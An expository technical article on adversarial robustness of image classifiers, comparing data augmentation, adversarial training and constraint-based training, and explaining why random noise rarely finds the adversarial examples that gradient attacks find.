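# Data augmentation, adversarial training and constraint-based training for neural-network robustness

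## Small perturbations, and the choices every training method makes

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone changes its input slightly. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. An image classifier can label nearly every picture in its test set correctly but mislabel copies that a person could not tell from the originals. Engineers use three main families of training methods to improve robustness. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the data. Adversarial training uses the alterations that most increase the current network's error. Training with a constraint loss adds a penalty whenever the network violates a stated condition, such as "the correct class keeps a probability above 0.52".

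Comparing the families takes care because they can differ both in which altered copies the network trains on and in what counts as a failure on those copies.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results, while others apply a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The constants are the network's weights, and training means finding good values for them. Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that people can read them as probabilities.

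Finding good weights requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which (with a single correct class) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over batches of data many thousands of times.

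This procedure does not optimize for robustness. As Albarghouthi points out, the standard objective is the average loss over the dataset, so it rewards correct predictions on the training images but not on slightly different images. The same calculus can also be used to increase the loss, by holding the weights fixed and using the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image.

### Adversarial examples

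In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a good classifier get it wrong. On some datasets, the altered images looked identical to the originals. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, including networks with a different architecture or different training data, so the errors are hard to attribute to the peculiarities of a single model.

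A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient computation could be enough to find such an image. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, yet GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, assigned the picture a different class. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below the precision of the file, since an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range.

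They attributed the failures to networks behaving too much like linear functions, an explanation that has held up less well than the demonstration. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it, that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and found that in practice they do not. The failures are not in dispute. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still takes them as its starting point and cites a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations. Training methods can be compared without settling the cause.

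### The epsilon-ball

Training a network to withstand small changes to its input requires a definition of "small change". The usual definition fixes a number, epsilon, and permits every input within distance epsilon of the original, a set called the epsilon-ball. A perturbation is a change that stays inside this ball, and an adversarial example is an input inside it on which the network fails.

A greyscale image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If epsilon is 0.1 and distance means the largest change to any single pixel, a pixel with value 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, regardless of how the other pixels change. With two pixels the permitted region would be a square, and with three a cube. With 784 it is a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 0.2, which is still called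 a ball. Near black or white the cube extends beyond the possible pixel values, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) removes the part that does not correspond to a valid image.

The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Suppose a drip of ink turns one pixel of a 784-pixel image from black to white. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the new image is at distance 1 from the original, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance also puts the new image at 1, but it puts the all-black and all-white images 28 apart, the square root of 784. The largest-change distance therefore suits faint noise spread over the whole image, and Euclidean distance suits a strong change to a few pixels. The largest-change distance, whose ball is a cube, is standard in experiments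 that compare these training methods.

Epsilon has no natural value either. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST because each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. Other experiments on small greyscale images use 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A network that looks robust at 0.1 may fail constantly at 0.3, so a robustness figure means little without its epsilon.

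Using the ball also assumes that the correct answer is the same everywhere inside it. This is safe for a clearly written 7 but doubtful for a scrawl halfway between a 7 and a 9, where a slight change should perhaps alter the answer, as Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*.

### Region, point selection and loss

All three families of training aim at a statement of the same form:

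for every x in the epsilon-ball around the original image, condition P holds at x.

This requirement is difficult because it covers every point in the ball, and the ball contains infinitely many. Even if each pixel can take only the 256 levels of an 8-bit image, the number of distinct images in the ball of radius 0.1 has more than a thousand digits. A training run can evaluate the network on only a handful of them per original image, in the hope that good behaviour at those points extends to the others.

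So an engineer has to choose a region, a way of picking points from it, and a loss to apply at those points. Much of what the three families do fits one template:

total loss = α × (prediction loss at the original image) + β × (penalty at the chosen point).

The weights α and β balance classifying the original image correctly against behaving well on nearby images. Some versions of adversarial training set α to zero and train only on the perturbed image. The table classifies each family of methods by its usual choices.

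| Family | Region | How the engineer picks points | Loss at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Epsilon-ball | At random | Prediction loss, with the original label |
| Adversarial training | Epsilon-ball | By gradient steps that raise the loss (FGSM or PGD) | Prediction loss, with the original label |
| Constraint-based training | Epsilon-ball, or another box of permitted inputs | Usually by gradient steps (PGD) | Constraint loss, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the condition |

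The table's columns show why the three families are easy to confuse. Data augmentation and adversarial training use the same loss but pick points differently. Adversarial training and constraint-based training usually use the same search but different losses. Data augmentation and constraint-based training differ in both the loss and how they pick points, so if the constraint-trained network turns out more robust, that result alone doesn't establish whether the constraint or the gradient search is responsible.

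These are only the usual combinations, because a constraint loss and a search for adversarial examples can each be used without the other. Casadio and colleagues call the choice of sampling method "orthogonal" to the choice of condition, and they also ran data augmentation with points chosen by gradient instead of at random. Flinkow and colleagues describe PYLON, a software framework that trains with constraints on the network's outputs but does not search for adversarial examples.

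The region is also a free choice. Flinkow and colleagues replace the ball with any box that has fixed lower and upper limits for each input. This makes little difference for images, but it matters for a controller whose inputs are speeds and angles. For example, "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" describes a sensible region that is not a ball around any data point.

### Four conditions

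The template leaves the condition P open, and people mean several different things by "robust". Casadio and colleagues distinguish four conditions, each of which has to hold everywhere in the epsilon-ball:

- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class stays above a fixed threshold.
- Standard robustness: the network's output moves by at most a fixed distance, delta, from its output on the original image.
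- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most L times the distance that the input moved, where L is a fixed number.

With L equal to 10, for instance, Lipschitz robustness lets the output move by at most 1 when the input moves by 0.1, and by at most 0.1 when the input moves by 0.01. Standard robustness applies the same limit on output change throughout the ball.

Classification robustness and its strong version depend on the correct answer, while standard and Lipschitz robustness, as defined here, only compare the network's outputs with each other. A network that returns identical scores for every image is useless but perfectly satisfies standard and Lipschitz robustness, so experiments report ordinary accuracy alongside robustness. Some of the logical relations between the four conditions are less obvious and affect which one is worth training for.

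Two experiments can report the same condition by name but test rather different things, because the name does not determine how strict the condition is. Casadio and colleagues set delta to 10 for networks whose raw scores can run from −100 to 100, while Flinkow and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their MNIST experiment. The threshold in strong classification robustness also varies. Casadio and colleagues discuss it as a probability, with a value of 0.52, whereas *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the raw score before softmax.

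### Three measures

There are three ways to measure how well a trained network satisfies the chosen condition. The names below come from Casadio and colleagues.

Constraint accuracy measures how often random noise causes a failure. The experimenter draws points uniformly from the ball around each image and calculates the share that satisfy the condition. Casadio's group presents this as an estimate of how often an average user would encounter a violation. That interpretation seems generous, since users encounter blur, glare and bad framing far more often than independent noise on every pixel.

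Constraint security answers whether an attacker finds a failure. The experimenter runs an attack, normally PGD, on each image and reports the share of images on which the attack comes back empty-handed. (The terms are not universal: the paper that introduced DL2, a system for turning logical formulas into losses, uses "constraint accuracy" for this measure.)

Constraint satisfaction is the share of images for which a verifier proves that no point in the ball violates the condition. A verifier is a program, such as Marabou, that tries either to find such a proof or to produce a counterexample.

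Random noise and an attack can give very different results for the same network. Flinkow and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier in the ordinary way and tested it for standard robustness, with epsilon at 0.3 and delta at 0.05. It classified 99.30% of the test images correctly. Its constraint accuracy was 85.64%, meaning random noise broke the condition about one time in seven, so a test with random noise alone would have suggested that the network was fairly robust. Its constraint security was 0.49%, meaning the attack succeeded on all but about one image in two hundred.

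A successful attack is a real violation, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the constraint holds, because a better attack might have succeeded. Constraint security can therefore overestimate how often the network satisfies the constraint, but never underestimate it. Any error in verification is an underestimate, since a verifier that runs out of time leaves some true cases without a proof.

The gap between attack-based and verified results can be large. In one 2026 experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, networks trained on MNIST with a DL2 loss for strong classification robustness, at epsilon 0.1, had 100% constraint security. The verifier Marabou was then run on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. It proved the condition for 24.2% of them on average and ran out of time on 29.2%. For the remaining 46.6%, it found counterexamples that the attack had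 missed.

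## Why random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples in high dimensions

In the MNIST experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, a gradient-based attack broke the robustness condition far more often than random noise did, although both searched the same ball around the same images. Much of the difference comes from the large number of input values, an effect that already appears in a classifier with a single linear score.

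### A linear score

Take a classifier that multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The classifier picks one class if the score is above some cutoff and the other if it is below. With more than two classes, the score is the correct class's lead over one rival. If someone changes each pixel by at most epsilon, how far the score moves depends on how they choose the changes.

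An attacker who knows the weights can choose pixel by pixel. Where a weight is positive, raising the pixel by epsilon pushes the score up, and where a weight is negative, lowering the pixel does the same. Every pixel then contributes in the same direction, so

largest change = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

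A program that samples uniformly from the ball ignores the weights. It picks each pixel's change independently, anywhere between −ε and ε. Such a change is zero on average and has variance ε²/3, and the variances of independent terms add up. The score therefore changes by zero on average, with

standard deviation = (ε/√3) × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²).

The square root is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. It is usually much smaller than the sum of the weights' absolute values, because the positive and negative contributions in a random perturbation mostly cancel.

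Suppose every weight is either 1 or −1. The largest possible change in the score is εd, and the standard deviation of a random change is ε√(d/3), so the worst case lies √(3d) standard deviations from the mean. For an MNIST image (d = 784) with ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the score by 78.4. A random perturbation typically moves it by about 1.6, and half of random perturbations move it in the harmless direction.

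An adversarial example may not need the whole worst-case change. Suppose the classifier fails once the score has moved by 10% of the worst-case change. Such a classifier is fragile, because an attacker could break it by changing each pixel by 0.01 when the ball permits 0.1. Since a sum of many independent terms is close to normally distributed, the chance that a random sample breaks the classifier is roughly the chance that a normal variable lands more than 0.1 × √(3d) standard deviations above its average.

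| Number of input values (d) | Worst case, in standard deviations | Change that causes a failure, in standard deviations | Chance that one random sample succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.39 | about 35% |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 48.5 | 4.85 | about 6 in 10 million |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 96 | 9.6 | about 4 in 10²² |

For a network with five inputs, random sampling finds a failure after about three tries. With 784 inputs, it takes about 1.6 million tries per image. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs per image, because each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. At that size, a computer that tested a billion samples a second would need about 80,000 years on average to find a failure.

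Drawing many samples and keeping the worst one helps little. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change found in a million draws is therefore about 5% of the worst-case change, which tightly limits what training on the worst of several random draws can achieve.

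### Size and direction

Random perturbations rarely find adversarial examples because they point in the wrong direction, not because they are too small. The worst case sits at a corner of the cube, and a typical random point is about 58% as far from the centre as the corners are in Euclidean distance.

Sampling only the corners, so that every pixel changes by exactly plus or minus epsilon, removes the factor of √3. For the fragile classifier with 784 inputs, this raises the chance of success from 6 in 10 million to about 1 in 400. With 3,072 inputs, the chance is still only about 1.5 in 100 million, because the worst case is √d standard deviations from the mean, a distance that still grows with the number of pixels.

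The same thing happens in a Euclidean ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a formula for where a flat boundary must pass to cut off a given share of the ball's volume. When the number of dimensions d is large, a boundary that cuts off 1% is about 2.33/√d of the radius from the centre. For 3,072 inputs, that is about 4% of the radius. So a classifier can be right on 99% of the ball even though its boundary is only about 1/24 as far from the image as it would need to be for the whole ball to be safe.

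### Unequal weights

The numbers in the table describe an idealised linear classifier, but real networks are not linear. Noise on a mostly black digit image also shifts the score on average once the program has removed invalid pixel values, because black pixels can only get brighter. Real weights also differ in size, which is the easiest of these complications to account for.

For any weights, the worst case lies √3 × (sum of absolute weights) / (Euclidean length of the weights) standard deviations from the mean. Squaring the ratio of the sum to the length gives an effective number of dimensions, which equals d if all the weights have the same size and falls towards 1 as a few weights dominate.

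Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, point out the extreme case, where only the first pixel has any weight. The problem is then one-dimensional however large the image is, and a failure that requires 10% of the worst-case change occurs in 45% of random samples. They also work out the typical case, where the weights point in a random direction. The ratio of sum to length then approaches √(2/π) × √d, which makes the effective dimension about 64% of d.

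Even that modest reduction raises the chance of finding the 10% failure from 6 in 10 million to about 5 in 100,000 at 784 inputs, and from 4 in 10²² to about 9 in 10¹⁵ at 3,072. Both chances are still tiny, but changes this large mean that the figures in the table are not reliable predictions for a particular network.

### What stays fixed as the dimension grows

The table also assumes that the required change is always 10% of the worst-case change. Since the worst case grows with d, this moves the decision boundary further away as the image gets larger. If the boundary instead stays at a fixed Euclidean distance from the image, uniform noise from the cube crosses it about equally often in any high dimension, because the noise always has a standard deviation of ε/√3 in the direction of the boundary. The attacker's reach, however, grows like ε√d. The gap between noise and attack widens under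 either assumption, but the chance that a random sample crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially only under the first.

Measurements on real images show that attackers benefit from higher dimensionality. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, so that the number of pixels varied while the content stayed the same. Across a range of architectures, including some built for robustness, attacks on the larger versions needed less distortion to reach the same success rate.

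The results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also count against the popular explanation that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. Several theorems support that explanation, but they assume that each class of images spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible images. The researchers found that real classes occupy an ever smaller part of that space as the resolution rises. They leave open whether the data or the architecture of the networks is responsible for the vulnerability. The argument about random sampling still holds, because it assumes a nearby boundary and only concerns the chance that a random sample crosses it.

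### Curved boundaries and random subspaces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this carries over to networks with curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Let r be the Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In a random direction, the distance to the boundary is on the order of √d × r.

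The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The vector's component along the direction straight to the boundary therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. If the boundary is a distance r away, a move in a random direction has to be about √d times as long to cover that distance.

The same reasoning covers a case between pure chance and a full attack, in which an attacker searches for the best perturbation that combines only m randomly chosen directions. The useful component now has a typical length of √(m/d), so the attacker needs a perturbation of about √(d/m) × r. If m is 1% of d, that is only 10 times r. Pure chance would require nearly 400 times r for an image with 150,528 input values, the usual size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore loses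 fairly little, provided that it searches within them.

The proof requires the boundary to have low curvature, which Fawzi and colleagues measure by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. When m is 1% of d and reasonably large, this radius must be at least about 500 times r, which is a demanding requirement. They could not compute the curvature of a real network's boundary directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except at points where three classes meet.

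Their better evidence is that the formula's predictions closely match measurements. For four image classifiers, they measured the smallest successful perturbation in random subspaces and divided it by the predicted size. Averaged over 1,000 images, this ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network, from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions. The ratio varies more for individual images, especially on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions means only about eight directions.

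Franceschi and colleagues ran a similar test with uniform noise in a cube around the image. They measured how large the cube must be before 1.5% of random samples change the predicted class, and compared this with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They fitted a single constant on a linear MNIST classifier, and the formula also closely matched measurements on VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet. By that formula, noise must be about 160 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation on an ImageNet-sized image. This explains why classifiers tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. Most images kept their label after quantization to 3 bits, even though the damage was visible.

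Restricting an attacker to a few pixels weakens the attack more when the permitted region is a cube than when it is a Euclidean ball. In the cube, an attacker who may change only m of the d pixels can use only those pixels' share of the sum of absolute weights, about m/d of it. Using 1% of the pixels therefore reduces the attack's effect by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 for the ball. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested both scaling rules by running PGD in random subspaces. In their largest experiment, they attacked 10,000 ImageNet images, using a new random set of coordinates for each. The success rate dropped sharply only when PGD could change fewer than about 10% of the coordinates. When they rescaled epsilon by m/d for the cube, or by √(m/d) for Euclidean distance, the success curves for different values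 of m nearly coincided.

A rule from a toy linear model fits a 50-layer network surprisingly well. Godfrey and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. But the fit is for averages over randomly chosen subspaces, and an attacker who chooses the subspace carefully can probably do better.

### Stable under noise, fragile under attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and ran a gradient-based attack on every image. The attack succeeded on most images, with changes that are hard to see. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Euclidean length of the successful attack. Most of the images were still classified correctly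 under even the largest random perturbations, some of which made the picture difficult for a person to recognise.

This roughly matches the root-d rule. With 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, so random noise would typically need to be about 55 times the attack's size to cause an error, and noise at 10 times its size is well short of that.

They also proved a version of the result for a simple model. Points of two classes lie uniformly in two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, whose centres are a distance 2a apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its equator, so a typical point ends up at a distance of about a from the boundary. Three things then hold at once. The classifier is almost always right, almost every point has an adversarial example slightly further than a away, and a random perturbation from a ball of radius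 s causes an error with probability at most

(1 − (a/(1 + s))²)^(n/2).

For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, n is 196,608. With a = 0.05 and s = 0.1, nearly every point has an adversarial example nearby, but the probability that a random perturbation produces one is below 1 in 10⁸⁸. Making the noise 25 times as large raises this upper bound only to about 2 in a billion.

Real images don't fill two balls, though Sutton and colleagues extend the argument to less regular distributions and curved boundaries. A more important limitation is that the bound falls exponentially only if the noise has a fixed Euclidean size. If the noise is drawn from a cube with fixed epsilon, its Euclidean length grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of pixels, and exponential decay is no longer guaranteed. The result in the linear case also depended on what was held fixed.

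### How much of the ball is adversarial

Researchers now directly measure the share of the ball on which a network fails. The remaining share, where the network stays correct, is usually called probabilistic robustness. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it for 229 trained networks on seven datasets, using 100 random draws per test image.

One of their networks is a ResNet-18 (a common medium-sized image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. With epsilon at 8/255, or about 0.03, it correctly classified 97.64% of uniform random perturbations of the images it had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0.0%. So under 3% of the ball was adversarial on average, yet the attack found an adversarial example around every image.

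The errors were unevenly distributed across images. For about 90% of the correctly classified images, at most one draw in 100 caused an error, while for about 5%, more than ten did. Random testing thus mainly identifies images that are very close to a boundary. It finds more errors as the ball grows, and with epsilon at 0.12 the same network classified only 47.07% of draws correctly.

An attack can still succeed when a smaller share of perturbations is adversarial. Zhang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on PGD perturbations correctly classified 99.63% of random draws at the smaller radius. A PGD attack still cut its accuracy from 83.83% to 49.46%.

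The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a method that aims to shrink the adversarial share of the ball instead of concentrating on the single worst point. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it achieved higher probabilistic robustness than standard adversarial training and several variants, but slightly lower accuracy under attack than standard adversarial training. Reducing the share is the right goal if disturbances are random, but an attacker needs only one adversarial point, however small the region around it.

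### What a clean random test proves

Suppose a tester draws n random perturbations of an image and none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

With 100 clean draws, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%. Ruling out a failure rate of 6 in 10 million, as in the linear MNIST example, takes about five million clean draws on a single image. Constraint accuracies of 98 to 100%, which are common in experiments on small images, are therefore weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist.

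No number of correctly classified random samples can show that a region contains no adversarial examples. The ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image contains so many distinct images that, even if one in ten billion were adversarial, the number of adversarial images would still have more than a thousand digits. The bound that sampling gives on the adversarial fraction also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and an attacker doesn't sample from that distribution.

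Random sampling can miss violations even in tiny networks. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide against 500 conditions that it might or might not satisfy. The network was small enough for formal verification, which showed that 172 of the conditions had violations and 328 had none. Ten billion uniform samples per condition found no violation for 8 of the 172. By the 3/n rule, a tester could correctly have concluded that violations of those 8 conditions are rarer than about 3 in ten billion, but not that there were none.

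Webb and colleagues nevertheless defend failure rates as a measure of safety. It may be impossible to make a large network completely robust, and formal verification may take too much computation, but an engineer can often say what level of risk is acceptable. Their defense seems reasonable when the inputs vary by chance. They concede that the measure may be inappropriate against an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than the number of counterexamples.

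### Random search with feedback

A random search can still work well for finding adversarial examples if it makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. This differs from blind sampling, which fails because each draw ignores the results of the earlier ones.

Webb and colleagues found violations of all 172 conditions with a method of this kind, called adaptive multi-level splitting. It starts with 10,000 random points and measures how close each comes to violating the condition. It keeps the closest tenth, copies them until there are 10,000 points again, and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls back below the level already reached. Then it repeats these steps from the new level. Nine rounds that each keep one point in ten reach events with a probability of about one in a billion. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round also gives an estimate of the failure rate.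 A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for the ten billion purely random samples.

For a linear classifier, a search that uses feedback from the score can find the exact worst case without access to the weights. It raises one pixel to its upper limit and checks the score. If the score moved towards the cutoff, the search keeps the change. Otherwise, it sets the pixel to its lower limit. Repeating this for every pixel takes 3,072 checks for a CIFAR-10 image, while random sampling without feedback needs about 2.5 × 10²¹ draws on average to achieve a tenth of the same change in score.

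*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) uses this idea to attack real networks. It treats the network as linear within the small cube, applies the pixel-by-pixel rule, and then repeats the rule from the new point in case the linear approximation was poor. To save queries, it changes groups of neighbouring pixels together. Zhang et al. say that unguided random testing often finds no adversarial example even after a huge number of queries.

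*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) keeps more of the randomness. It begins by adding vertical stripes of plus or minus epsilon to the image. At each step it picks a square patch at a random position, randomly sets the perturbation in each colour channel of the patch to plus or minus epsilon, and queries the network. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The patches get smaller over the search, which can run for up to 10,000 steps. Except at pixels near black or white, the perturbation is always at a corner of the cube, where successful perturbations usually lie.

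Andriushchenko and colleagues note that Square Attack's search is different from random sampling inside the permitted region. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between about a half and a third as many queries as the best earlier attack of its type. On some standard benchmarks it had a higher success rate than attacks that use gradients. One reason is that certain defences make a network's gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, and Square Attack uses only the network's output scores.

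Guided search still needs hundreds or thousands of queries per image, which is practical for testing a finished network but slow inside a training loop that visits every image many times. A training program has access to the weights, so it can use less computation by calculating the gradient once to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss.

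## Training on randomly sampled perturbations

The simplest way to train on perturbations does no searching at all. For each image in a batch, the training program takes four steps:

1. It draws a perturbation at random from the epsilon-ball.
2. It adds the perturbation to the image and clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.
3. It computes the prediction loss on the altered image, using the original label.
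4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Training on randomly perturbed copies adds almost no training time if the copies replace the originals. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds with uniform noise, the same as ordinary training, and 30 seconds with PGD.

### Fixed copies and fresh draws

An engineer can make the noisy copies once, before training, or have the program draw a new perturbation each time it uses an image. With ten fixed copies per image, the loss depends on ten points in each ball, and a large network can memorise them. If the perturbations are redrawn, a hundred passes through the data use a hundred different points per image, and the average loss over training approximates the average over the whole ball.

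*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes the general practice as adding fresh noise each time a data point is presented. Bishop's intuition is that the noise smears out each data point, which makes it hard for the network to fit individual points exactly. The drawback is slower learning, because the program has to present many more samples to average out the noise (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992, *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*).

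### What the average loss penalises

A Taylor expansion shows what averaging over the ball adds to the ordinary loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Under uniform noise each pixel's change averages zero, so the term g·δ cancels. For every draw that climbs the slope, there is an equally likely draw that goes down it. The changes are also independent, with variance ε²/3, so only the diagonal entries of H survive in the last term:

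average loss ≈ L(x) + (ε²/6) × trace(H).

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the curvatures of the loss along each pixel. This sum is the same for any set of d perpendicular directions, so the steepest direction gets no more weight than the others. An attack exploits the first-order term that cancelled, which it can raise to ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

Noise training still puts some pressure on slopes, because cross-entropy is itself curved. Take a two-class classifier whose lead for the correct class is linear in the pixels, with weights w, and let p be the probability it gives that class. Then

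trace(H) = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + … + w_d²).

The factor p(1 − p) makes the penalty tiny once the classifier is confident. Suppose an MNIST-sized classifier has 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and the perturbations have ε = 0.1. Random noise raises its average loss from 0.0100 to 0.0102. The worst perturbation in the same ball raises the loss to about 3.3 and changes the predicted class. Training that minimizes only the average loss would therefore do very little to correct this vulnerability.

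Bishop established the link between noise and regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty that keeps a model simple or smooth. He started with squared error, to which the noise adds two terms. One contains the squared slopes of the network's outputs, and the other multiplies each output's error by that output's curvature. A. R. Webb had derived this form in 1993, but it is a poor training objective because the curvature term can be negative. Bishop showed that the curvature term vanishes, to leading order, at the minimum, where the network outputs the average target for each input and the errors cancel. This leaves a penalty on squared slopes, known as Tikhonov regularisation. His version for cross-entropy agrees with the two-class formula above.

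The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a flexible network. At an epsilon of 0.1 or more, the terms it drops can matter, so the formula is more useful for explaining what noise training favours than for predicting a particular network's loss.

### Robustness to random noise

Training on random noise does make a network more robust to random noise. The table gives results from Zhang and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise of two sizes. Their scores include only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The "all images" columns show those scores multiplied by the clean accuracy, so that images misclassified without noise count as failures.

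| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.03, correctly classified images | ε = 0.03, all images | ε = 0.12, correctly classified images | ε = 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 92.8% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

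Training on Gaussian noise makes a network more robust than training on uniform noise, even when the test noise is uniform. This is probably because Gaussian noise is stronger at the same nominal size, as suggested by the fact that it also caused errors in the ordinary network more often.

PGD training has the best scores among correctly classified images. In the "all images" columns, however, the noise-trained networks are right about nine points more often than the PGD-trained one at the smaller radius, and Gaussian training matches PGD training at the larger radius. These results make it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training provides robustness to noise "for free", or their cautious suggestion that there may be little practical need for separate methods. An engineer who only worries about random noise would lose ten points of clean accuracy by using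 PGD training, with little or no benefit.

Noise training provides practically no robustness to adversarial attacks. The network trained on uniform noise had 0.05% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues found near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack for noise training across their datasets and architectures.

### Blur, weather and other corruptions

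Real photographs also contain blur, fog and compression errors. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, tested whether training with noise helps with these too. They drew perturbations from p-norm balls, whose shape depends on p. A p-norm raises the size of each pixel's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p to 2 gives Euclidean distance, and as p grows the ball approaches a cube. For p = 0, they instead set a random share of the pixel values to 0 or 1.

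They tested the networks on a benchmark of 19 corruptions at five severities each. Four of the 19 are kinds of noise, so they also reported the average error on the other 15. These are the error rates for a DenseNet, a type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean images | All 19 corruptions | The 15 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.21% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
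| Uniform noise from a cube, ε = 0.02 | 25.05% | 48.63% | 45.47% |
| Uniform noise from a cube, ε = 0.04 | 28.89% | 47.69% | 47.04% |
| Mixture of p = 0, p = 2 and the cube, ten sizes each | 26.04% | 39.31% | 41.75% |

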